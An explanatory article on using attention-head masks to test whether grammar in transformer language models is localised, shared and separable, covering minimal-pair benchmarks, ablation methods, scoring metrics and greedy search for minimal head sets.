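# Attention-head masks and the modularity of grammar in language models

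## Attention heads, minimal pairs and what a modular grammar would be

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. Its developers do not program grammar into it, but it learns from its training text to give "The cats annoy Tim" a higher probability than "The cats annoys Tim". Some part of its computation must therefore represent that *cats* is plural and that the verb has to match. Research on attention-head masks tries to find out which part. Most current language models are transformers, networks whose layers each contain several parallel units called attention heads. A head mask keeps some of these heads on and turns the others off. If a model still gives the correct sentence a higher probability with only a handful of heads on, those heads carry, in some sense, the agreement rule. Whether the same heads also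 serve other rules of grammar, and whether turning them off would impair anything else, are separate questions that the phrase "modular grammar" tends to blur.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. This vector initially represents the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

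An attention head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the current vectors by learned matrices to get a query $q_i$ for the position $i$ that is to receive information, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each position $j$ that might supply it. Then it computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

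where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$, so the result $o_i$ is a weighted average of values. In GPT-style models $j$ covers only position $i$ and those before it; in BERT, an older model that learned by filling in blanks, it covers the whole text.

In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the model has to predict a verb at *Cheryl*, where the vector began as that of a singular name. The information that the subject is plural has to come from *sisters*, and a head that gives *sisters* a high weight can move it to *Cheryl*'s position.

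The other main component of a layer is the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feedforward network). It passes a vector through one matrix, a non-linear function and a second matrix, and adds the result back. The introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it does this for each token independently. An MLP block can therefore rework the plural once it has reached *Cheryl*, but cannot move it there. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this generally as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions, and that within it only the heads read from other positions. Since much of grammar consists of relations between words, the heads are a sensible place to look. However, a head mask leaves the MLP blocks running, so a small set of heads never implements a rule alone. Heads are also a convenient choice, since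 Elhage and colleagues admit to having had much less success in understanding MLP layers.

One layer with $H$ heads then amounts to two additions:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, o_i^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $W_O^h$ is the matrix that converts head $h$'s result to the length of the residual stream. Textbooks usually join the results of all heads end to end and multiply them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same answer as a sum. Switching off a head deletes one term from the sum. The vector keeps its length and later layers still receive an input of the shape they expect, so nobody has to rebuild or retrain the model. (In many newer models groups of heads share keys and values to save computation. Each head still has its own query and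 output, so the switches work there too.)

Masking a head changes the contents of the input to later layers but not its shape. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, warn that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, an effect called self-repair. Removing a head can therefore have little effect even when the head contributes to the intact model's output.

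### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

The usual test of whether a model still handles a grammatical structure is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not. Each sentence's score is its log-probability under the model, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. The model passes if the grammatical sentence scores higher, and the difference between the two scores is its margin. Because the two sentences share nearly all their words, the effects of length and word frequency mostly cancel out.

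*BLiMP* (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs; Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 kinds of English minimal pair, called paradigms, with 1,000 pairs in each. A script generated the pairs by filling templates written by linguists from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The paradigms fall into 12 broader phenomena, six of which matter most for the research on masks. The scores below are percentages correct over each whole phenomenon for GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and for individual human judges. Guessing would give 50.

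| Construction | Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | a present-tense verb matches its subject in number | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | *this* and *that* take singular nouns, *these* and *those* plural ones | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 93.3 | 92.2 |
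| Reflexive binding | *himself* must refer to someone in its own clause | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Filler-gap dependency | a fronted question word goes with an empty slot later on | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Island effect | some phrases do not let a question word out | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |
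| Negative polarity licensing | words like *ever* need a negative or similar setting | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |

Scores have risen since. In their systematic review *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) found the best transformer at or above human level in 7 of 11 BLiMP categories. The original BLiMP has 12 categories, and *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) counts 13, so it is safer to compare papers using the 67 paradigms.

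GPT-2 was right on 97% of the basic pairs in which the ungrammatical sentence has a question word but no gap to go with it ("Danielle finds out who many organizations have alarmed Chad"). It was right on only 56% of those in which the ungrammatical sentence has a gap but no question word, like the pair about Brett. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the model's success does not clearly depend on a general link between question word and gap. When accuracy varies this much within one phenomenon, it would be odd to assume in advance that one set of heads is responsible for it.

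Determiner-noun agreement raises a different difficulty because the two words can be adjacent, as in "that chair", and a transformer with no attention heads can still learn which words tend to follow *that*. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scores 70.0 on this phenomenon. When an adjective separates the two words, its accuracy drops by 35 points on average, while the neural models lose only 3 to 5. A mask with very few heads for the adjacent version would therefore be less impressive than it looks.

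The templates also have drawbacks. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Implausibility affects both sentences of a pair about equally, so it does little harm to the comparison. Low diversity is more serious for masks, since a search over a thousand sentences with nearly the same pattern may find heads that matter for that pattern rather than for the grammatical rule.

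### Three claims inside "modular grammar"

Suppose that masks have picked out the heads behind several structures. Calling the grammar modular could then mean that each structure needs only a few heads (localisation), that related structures use the same heads (sharing), or that removing those heads spares the model's other abilities (separation). None of these implies the others. Imagine three models with 100 heads each, all of which can do two kinds of agreement and recall capital cities:

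| | Heads for subject-verb agreement | Heads for determiner-noun agreement | Heads for capital cities | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1–3 | 4–6 | 1–20 | localisation only |
| Model B | 1–70 | 1–70 | 31–100 | sharing only |
| Model C | 1–40 | 41–80 | 81–100 | separation only |

Three heads are enough for subject-verb agreement in model A, and someone who studied only that task might mistake them for a grammar module. But the other kind of agreement uses different heads, and removing any of the six impairs the model's recall of geography. Model C uses 80 heads for agreement, with no overlap between the two kinds, but removing all of them would leave its recall of capitals intact. Model B also suggests a measurement problem. Any two sets of 70 heads out of 100 share at least 40, so a raw overlap means little without knowing how much to expect by chance.

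A grammar is fully modular when related structures share attention heads that unrelated tasks do not need. This requires sharing and separation, but does not strictly require localisation, since a module could be large.

### Symbol-like or spread out

Linguists have traditionally described grammar with discrete symbols such as *noun*, *plural* and *subject*, while neural networks compute with continuous quantities and might be expected to spread each grammatical distinction over many of them. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that language models work in both ways. The non-linear functions in a network can act almost like on/off switches for some inputs and vary smoothly for others. On Boleda's reading of the evidence, training leads models to use the switch-like range for much of grammar and the smooth range for word meaning.

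Boleda calls an encoding near-discrete when a small sub-unit of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information, in a way people can interpret. One example is an older translation model in which changing a single neuron turned a French verb from past to present tense (*a appuyé* became *appuie*). Another is a group of heads in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary* by finding the repeated name and copying the other one.

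If this is right, masks for grammar should be small. But the definition allows more than one sub-unit to do the same job. In the GPT-2 example, back-up heads partly took over when researchers disabled the heads that copy the name. The near-discrete view is therefore compatible with several small sets of heads that can each do the job, and with a removal experiment that shows almost no damage. Boleda concedes that the definition is fuzzy, which makes the view hard to refute with masks alone.

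The expectation that grammar is spread out rests on the same redundancy, and also on the claim that most units have several unrelated functions. Boleda cites a manual inspection of GPT-2-small that classed around 90% of its heads this way. Boleda stresses the other 10%, which have one function although nothing requires it. But the 90% matter more for separation, because a head with several functions can't be switched off for only one of them.

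Grammar might also be separable in ways that a head mask cannot capture, because a mask can only keep or drop whole heads. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Separation was poorest when the method sorted individual units into two groups, and best when it could first recombine the units by any invertible linear transformation, which allows a subspace to span many units.

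### What attention patterns could and could not show

Some of the evidence on the near-discrete side goes back to 2019, when several groups read grammar directly off the attention weights. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of the 144 heads in base-sized BERT as a crude parser. For every word, the other word with the highest weight counted as the head's guess at a dependency, the link between a word and the word it modifies or completes. They checked the guesses against annotated newspaper sentences and compared the results with a baseline that always points a fixed distance to the left or right. One head linked determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy (baseline 51.7%), and another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy (baseline 40.0%). The best head for subjects was 58.5% accurate (baseline 45.5%). Over all relations,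 the best single head reached 34.5%, not far above the 26.3% from always choosing the next word.

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise on larger BERT models and on RoBERTa, a retrained variant, and again found heads that specialise in single relations. They also assembled each head's weights into complete sentence trees, but no head's trees were substantially better than a trivial baseline in which every word attaches to its neighbour. According to the survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), one type of dependency is often split across many heads, and many heads can have the same function.

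All this evidence comes from attention weights, and it is weaker than it seems. A head's output is a sum of weights times vectors, so a high weight on a short vector contributes little, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) pointed out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) adds that vectors can also point away from the combined output, and that each head's weights sum to one regardless of how much the head contributes to the layer's result, so the weights cannot be used to rank heads against each other. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention goes to a marker that separates stretches of text, yet Clark and colleagues estimated that changing this attention would barely alter the model's output. They suspect that heads attend to the marker when they have no other function to perform. Even a head that writes grammatical information into the residual stream may have no influence if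 no later component uses that information.

Changing or removing the head and seeing whether the output changes settles the matter. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, did this early, with a translation model. After labelling heads by what they attended to, they removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part that processes the English sentence. This lowered the model's BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Heads that tracked neighbouring words or syntactic relations were the last to be pruned. The result is suggestive, but they kept training the model while pruning it and saw some functions move to other heads, so the remaining heads may not have been doing what they did in the original model.

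Few studies have followed. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, up to July 2025. Of these, 140 examine internal mechanisms, and 79% of those 140 report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But by the reviewers' count, purely observational methods make up 81% of the field. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles, and BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results. Binding, negative polarity and filler-gap dependencies have received far less attention than agreement. Once sorted, the studies were too few and too different for the reviewers to compare mechanisms across phenomena. The review lists near-symbolic mechanisms among the open questions.

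They found in behavioural tests that models that do well on some phenomena tend to do well on the others, and took this as a sign of a general syntactic ability. Heads shared across phenomena would produce this pattern, but so would better training that improved many separate mechanisms at once.

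## What a head mask does and what the search optimises

A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so a mask only has to multiply each contribution by a gate. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wrote the attention layer in this form:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} m_h\, W_O^h\, o_i^h, \qquad m_h \in \{0,1\}$$

Head $h$ is on when $m_h = 1$ and off when $m_h = 0$. A mask for the whole model has one gate $m_h$ for each head, so GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 gates. Some search methods, such as the one in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021), also allow values between 0 and 1 so that they can turn a head down gradually.

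The gate has to act before $W_O$ mixes the heads. Attention software usually returns only the finished sum, and zeroing a head-sized slice of that sum removes a little of every head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect in GPT-2 small on a task of repeating a four-word sequence. Across the 144 heads, importance scores from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five highest-scoring heads. The faulty code still changes the model's output, so researchers get no warning of the mistake.

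### The search problem

Let $F$ be the full set of heads, $K$ the heads that a mask keeps, and $S(K)$ the model's score on some grammatical structure with only those heads on. The aim is the smallest $K$ that preserves a chosen share $\tau$ of the full score, say 90%:

$$\min_K |K| \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(K) \ge \tau\, S(F)$$

Alternatively, the search can charge a price $\lambda$ for every head it keeps:

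$$\max_K \; S(K) - \lambda |K|$$

The two versions are nearly equivalent. An optimal mask under the second is always the smallest one that reaches its score, since a smaller mask with the same score would have a lower penalty. But the second version can miss a mask that is the best for its size. If the best masks with one, two and three heads score 1, 1.5 and 3, no value of $\lambda$ selects the two-head mask. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a study of pruning to reduce memorised text, combines a limit on how far the model's loss may rise with a penalty on every active head. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, so heads cannot take on new functions as they did in the early translation study.

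A share of $S(F)$ is a poor yardstick when the model scores well with no heads at all, as it might on "that chair". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore subtracts the score of a fully ablated model. For head masks this becomes

$$\text{faithfulness}(K) = \frac{S(K) - S(\varnothing)}{S(F) - S(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every head is off. The result is 0 if the kept heads add nothing to what the rest of the model can do without heads, and 1 if they match the full model.

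With 144 heads there are $2^{144}$ masks, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Testing a billion per second would take around $7 \times 10^{26}$ years. Practical methods therefore remove heads one at a time, sample masks or follow gradients, and the "smallest" set they find is usually smallest only in a weaker sense. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a locally minimal set, which stops meeting the criterion if any single component is removed, from a subset-minimal one, which stops meeting it if any combination of components is removed. The two can differ when heads cancel each other out. Suppose the score must stay within 1 of the full model's, and one head adds 3 while another subtracts 3. Removing either head breaks the condition but removing both does not, so a search that tries one head at a time keeps them both.

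### An example with four heads

A hypothetical model has four heads and is scored by its margin for *bake* over *bakes* after "The sisters of Cheryl". Head A or head B alone adds 2 to the margin, and both together still add only 2. Head C subtracts 1 and head D does nothing.

| Heads on | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (full model) | 1 |
| B, C, D | 1 |
| A, C, D | 1 |
| A, B, D | 2 |
| A, B, C | 1 |
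| C, D | −1 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |

Switching off each head in turn measures what that head adds to the score when all the others are present, which is nothing if another head can do the same job. Here, only C has an effect when switched off alone. Switching off A, B or D alone changes nothing, but switching off A and B together makes the model prefer *bakes*.

A alone also scores twice as much as the full model, but only because the mask has removed a head that lowered the score. The increase doesn't show that the subnetwork represents agreement better, so scores above 100% are not evidence of an unusually good mask.

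Real models show both effects. Michel and colleagues removed, one at a time, the 96 heads that process the source sentence in a translation model. Only 8 of the removals made a statistically significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a transformer had an accuracy of 0.84 on its test task. Removing any one of four selected heads left it between 0.60 and 0.83, while removing all four lowered it to 0.15. The four separate losses add up to 0.37, but the joint loss is 0.69. Removing four control heads from the same layer together did not change accuracy, so the loss depends on which four heads are removed.

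Real redundancy is usually less complete than that of A and B. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which back-up components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. The remaining 30% can still be visible if the score is sensitive enough.

### Heads to keep and heads to remove

A search can look for a small set of heads that is enough on its own for the ability (a sufficient set) or for a small set whose removal destroys the ability (a necessary set). In the example, the smallest sufficient set has one head, either A or B. The smallest necessary set contains both, because heads that can stand in for each other must all be removed to destroy the ability.

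Heads that depend on each other have the opposite effect. Suppose that one head marks *sisters* as the subject and a second head copies the marked word's number to the verb's position. A sufficient set needs both heads, and removing either one breaks agreement. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and uses "adders" for components whose effects sum. It proves that the smallest set that captures everything whose removal matters contains all members of each OR gate and each adder, but only one member of each AND gate. The smallest sufficient set instead contains all members of each AND gate, but only one member of each OR gate.

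So a small necessary set is poor evidence for localisation. If an ability depends on a chain of a hundred heads, removing any one of them breaks it, even though it needs all hundred. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports a gap of about this size in models that process images and text. Removing 0.4% to 1.0% of the heads was typically enough to ruin predictions of one object's direction from another. But when the researchers kept only the top-ranked heads, they had to keep 71% to 100% of all heads before sufficiency passed 0.5, on a scale where the full model scores 1. They ranked heads by their individual effects and added them in that order, so a search over combinations might have found a smaller sufficient set, though it would have to be far smaller to close the gap.

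Necessity also needs a control, because removing enough heads of any kind will damage a model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the accuracy left after removing the chosen set $R$ with the accuracy left after removing a random set $R'$ of the same size and the same mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity}(R) = \frac{\text{acc}(F \setminus R') - \text{acc}(F \setminus R)}{\text{acc}(F)}$$

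*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) instead reports the share of the margin that a removal destroys. A share above 1 means the model's preference has flipped. For example, removing A and B takes the margin from 1 to −1, which is a share of 2.

An easier test of sufficiency leaves all heads running. Researchers run the model on "The sister of Cheryl" but overwrite the outputs of the chosen heads with those from "The sisters of Cheryl". If the model then prefers *bake*, the chosen heads carry enough information about the plural. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late component's output already reflects what earlier components computed, so this test may find only a cross-section of the mechanism. In the chain of a hundred heads, copying the last head's output would be enough. A set that passes this test may therefore fail when all other heads are off, so the sizes of the two kinds of "sufficient"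 set are not comparable.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same gates and adjusts them twice to make the model predict the right text, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (open) and once with a slight pressure towards 0 (closed). A head counts as facilitating if it stays open under pressure to close, interfering if it closes under pressure to stay open, and irrelevant if it follows the pressure both times. On a collection of syntax tasks, in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, 25.6% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation and 63.0% scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance. In the example, the procedure should class C as interfering and D as irrelevant. It would class one of A and B as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, because equally good masks exist and a single run settles on one of them.

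### What replaces a switched-off head

Setting a gate to 0 replaces the head's output with zeros, which is not the same as removing information. A head's output on a text $x$ consists of its average over many texts and a deviation from that average:

$$o^h(x) = \mu^h + \delta^h(x)$$

Only the deviation from the mean $\mu^h$ can carry information about the present text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that setting a head's output to zero removes both the mean and the deviation, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. Later layers were trained with $\mu^h$ always present, so zeroing gives them inputs that never occurred in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. If a mask keeps 10 of 144 heads and zeroes the rest, it removes the means of 134 heads. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found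 that more components had to be kept for good performance when the others were zeroed, as one would expect if other components rely on the means of even irrelevant heads.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the model needed. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the text as a different one or as something it has never seen. To measure a component's importance one wants only the first. They therefore replace the output with whichever constant does the least harm:

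$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big) \right]$$

Here $M_a(x)$ is the model's prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far this is from the normal prediction $M(x)$. Fixing the component at a constant removes all the information it carries about $x$. No other replacement chosen independently of $x$ has a lower average loss than the best constant, because the mean loss over several values of $a$ is never below the loss at the best one.

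They compared the options on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task about Mary and John. The table converts their median ratios into multiples of the importance found with optimal ablation.

| Replacement for the output | Measured importance (optimal = 1) | Rank correlation with the matched-text method |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | about 9 | 0.59 |
| Output from a random other text | about 5.6 | 0.83 |
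| Mean output | about 3 | 0.83 |
| Output from a matched text with other names | about 1.1 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.91 |

For the typical component, most of the importance found with zeros is spoofing by this measure. The low correlation for zeros means that they also change the order of the heads, whereas inflating all heads equally would do little harm. Random texts do worse than the mean, presumably because each one inserts specific, wrong information. Li and Janson acknowledge that the tuned constants in optimal ablation may activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task, but they think it unlikely that models have many such dormant mechanisms for complex tasks.

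The matched-text method is attractive for agreement because a matching text is easy to construct. Substituting an output from "The sister of Cheryl" removes the plural and leaves almost everything else in place. Li and Janson object that each new task takes human ingenuity and that the matched text reveals other information about the original. Keeping that other information can be an advantage for someone who only wants the heads that handle number.

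Information that is constant across the reference texts survives the ablation, so the choice of replacement partly defines the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates this with a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are *x*. The calculation depends on each character's position, which is the same for every input. A search that replaces values with zeros has to keep the connection that supplies positions, while a search that inserts values from other inputs can drop it. Likewise, a mean over sentences that all have a verb next preserves the information that a verb is expected, and the resulting mask will omit heads that supply it. If all those sentences have plural subjects, the mean also carries the plural, and a mask might seem to handle agreement with no relevant head on. The reference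 set therefore has to balance singular and plural subjects.

The original study of the name-completion task reported that its selected heads recovered 87% of the full model's margin. Miller and colleagues re-evaluated the same selection with other reasonable settings and got results above 100% and below 0%. But Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with means in place of zeros. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the two methods agreed for string operations with two arguments but not for those with one. Another replacement, used by Penzai's *KnockOutAttentionHeads* component, makes a switched-off head attend to the start of the text, where many heads attend by default. The sizes of two masks are comparable only if both studies used the same replacement.

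### How to score what is left

The probability of a grammatical sentence, taken alone, is a poor measure of grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as the product of two influences: how likely anyone is to express that message, and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. A mask chosen to maximise sentence probability would keep heads that predict likely topics. Comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair removes most of the message's influence, because both express nearly the same message.

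The margin can cover whole sentences or a single critical word. In a GPT-style model, everything before the first difference cancels out. If $c$ is the shared beginning, $v$ and $v'$ are the two verb forms, and $r$ is the shared remainder, then

$$\text{margin} = \log\frac{P(v \mid c)}{P(v' \mid c)} + \log\frac{P(r \mid c, v)}{P(r \mid c, v')}$$

The first term is the margin at the critical word. It isolates the choice of verb, whereas the second also depends on how an error affects the model's predictions for the words that follow, so the first is the cleaner score for agreement. It does not work for the filler-gap pair "Brett knew what/that many waiters find", because both *what* and *that* are acceptable when they appear and the error is only detectable at the missing object. Scoring such pairs requires the later words as well.

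Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the margin to most other scores because heads that favour both options equally don't affect it, and because contributions to it approximately add up. They warn that when a model strongly prefers the wrong option, any damage that makes it less certain of everything will raise the margin and look like an improvement, so they advise checking the two log-probabilities separately.

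Accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, is easier to interpret but discards most of the information, since a mask that leaves margins of 0.01 scores the same as one that leaves margins of 5. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time on the copying task and 0% on arithmetic, so accuracy could miss a loss of confidence on copying and could not fall any further on arithmetic. Log-probability still registered changes. Plain probability also has a floor. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that plain probability cannot reveal harmful heads when the ablation has already pushed the right answer's probability close to zero, while the margin still can.

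Every score of this kind improves when head C is removed. A researcher who wants to know how the intact model works, rather than how few heads could do the task, can instead require the subnetwork to reproduce the full model's output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with any difference between two probability distributions, in either direction. If the four-head model has to keep its original score of 1, the smallest set is A and C, or B and C, which is two heads instead of one. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that the divergence also reflects many differences in output that are unrelated to the task.

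An average can also hide failures on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the heads for name completion matched the full model on average but not on many single examples, where some scores were far above 100% and others were below 0%.

Earlier researchers often evaluated a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as part of speech from the model's vectors. Because the probe has its own parameters, it may learn the task itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tested this in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, using BERT models whose weights they had replaced with random values. A probe with one hidden layer still scored 53 at recognising names of people, places and organisations, compared with 85 on the trained model. They also tested a mask over the model's neurons with a simple classifier on top, which scored 31 on the random model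 and 88 on the trained one.

But masks can learn too. When Cao and colleagues randomised BERT's layers and kept its word vectors, their masks still reached 88% on parts of speech, against 93% on the trained model. Many words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so the word vectors alone account for much of that score, and choosing among random neurons may account for some of the rest. A head mask can learn much less this way, since its 144 on/off gates can store at most 144 bits. The search also doesn't need a classifier. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) optimised the mask directly on the model's output, which is easy with minimal pairs because the model already assigns a probability to each sentence.

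## Greedy and sampling-based search

Since nobody can test every mask, most searches build one in small steps. Greedy searches make whichever single change looks best at each step and never undo it. Sampling-based searches try random sets of heads and use the scores to work out which heads matter.

### Three greedy procedures

As before, $S(K)$ is the score with only the heads in $K$ turned on, and $F$ is the full set of heads. The target is the score the mask must preserve.

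```
ONE-SHOT RANKING
for each head h in F:
    effect[h] = S(F) - S(F without h)
return the k heads with the largest effects

FORWARD ADDITION
K = no heads
while S(K) < target:
    h = the head outside K for which S(K with h) is highest
    if S(K with h) <= S(K): stop
    K = K with h
return K

BACKWARD ELIMINATION
K = F
while K is not empty:
    h = the head in K for which S(K without h) is highest
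    if S(K without h) < target: stop
    K = K without h
return K
```

Each evaluation of $S$ means running the model on the whole test set, so the number of evaluations determines the cost. One-shot ranking needs one per head. Backward elimination on $N$ heads tries $N$ removals in the first round, $N-1$ in the second and so on, so going all the way down takes

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

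evaluations. This is 10,440 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 524,800 for a model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B. With a BLiMP paradigm of 1,000 pairs as the test set, 524,800 evaluations would mean scoring over a billion sentences. Forward addition costs the same if it runs to the end, but it is much cheaper when a few heads are enough. Adding the first ten heads out of 144 takes 1,395 evaluations, whereas backward elimination needs almost 10,400 to get down to ten.

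Some variants of elimination need less computation. One goes through the heads once in a fixed order and removes each head that the mask does not need, which takes $N$ evaluations. Repeating these passes until no more heads can be removed takes up to the order of $N^2$ evaluations, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that the result is locally minimal, meaning that each remaining head is individually indispensable. A binary search along the fixed order needs only about eight evaluations for 144 heads, but it guarantees only that at least one of the heads it keeps is indispensable.

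### Where greed fails

Suppose head E moves the plural from *sisters* to *Cheryl*'s position, and head F reads it there and raises the score of *bake*. The margin is 2 when both heads are on and 0 otherwise, and the other 142 heads have no effect. Forward addition tries each of the 144 heads alone, gets a margin of 0 every time and stops with an empty mask. Backward elimination removes the other 142 heads one by one and keeps E and F, because removing either would reduce the margin to 0.

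Dropping the stopping rule helps only a little. Forward addition would then break ties at random and, on average, add about 48 heads before it picked E or F. It would find the partner on the next step, but the mask would be full of useless heads. Trying pairs instead of single heads would solve this case, but the first step alone would take 10,296 evaluations, and the search would fail again for a chain of three heads.

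Heads that can replace each other cause the opposite problem. In the earlier four-head example, forward addition finds A or B immediately, while one-shot ranking gives both an effect of zero. Backward elimination removes one of them, then keeps the other because it has become indispensable. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* analyzes this problem for AND, OR and adder gates. A greedy search that removes components from a normal run recovers AND gates and adders in full but only part of each OR gate. A greedy search that starts from a run on an altered text and restores the original outputs one at a time recovers OR gates and adders in full but only part of each AND gate. Comparing the results of both searches therefore shows which components cooperate and which are back-ups, provided the searches are equally strict. Otherwise, a component that simply adds its effect to the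 others' can appear in only one result and be mistaken for part of an AND or OR gate.

Greedy elimination has a stronger guarantee if the criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding heads to a passing set never makes it fail. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that a single pass then ends in a subset-minimal set, which fails if any combination of its heads is removed. This is because a head that could not be removed early in the pass, when more heads were on, cannot be removed later with fewer on. The criterion is not monotonic for head masks when some heads lower the score, as head C did.

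Even a subset-minimal set need not be the smallest. If a head G could replace both E and F, a pass that tried G first would remove it and end up with two heads instead of one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a lower bound on the size of any sufficient set. Under a monotonic criterion, a sufficient set must contain at least one head from every group whose removal breaks the ability, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every such group found so far. In experiments on small image-recognition networks, some greedy results met this bound, which proves that they were the smallest possible. For GPT-2 small, testing every group of up to three heads would take as many as 497,784 evaluations.

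### Greedy search in practice

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, made an early comparison of adding heads with eliminating them. They worked with translation models whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, has 96 heads. In many heads they saw runs of neighbouring words that all attend to the same position, and suspected that these runs were phrases. Their algorithm adds up the evidence for each phrase over all heads and assembles the phrases into a tree. They then searched for the heads that gave the best trees, judged by how rarely an extracted phrase crossed a phrase found by a standard parser.

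The best sets contained 18 to 32 heads, depending on the language pair. Adding heads consistently beat eliminating them by about 2 percentage points. The selected heads improved the trees' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 3 to 10 points over using all 96. Mareček and Rosa chose the heads using only 100 sentences and suspect they overtuned the selection, so they draw no strong conclusions from the gain.

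The translation model kept all its heads on throughout, and only the tree-building algorithm ignored some of them, so these numbers do not describe a head mask in the present sense. Selecting one head could not affect how another worked, so the E–F problem could not arise in the model itself. Mareček and Rosa also kept adding heads until all were included and then took the best combination found along the way, so their search could not stall. Their result is therefore no reason to prefer addition when heads are actually turned off. About a third of the selected heads were in the first layer, where most heads attend to the same word, a neighbouring word or a short run of words, so much of what the selected heads capture may be adjacency.

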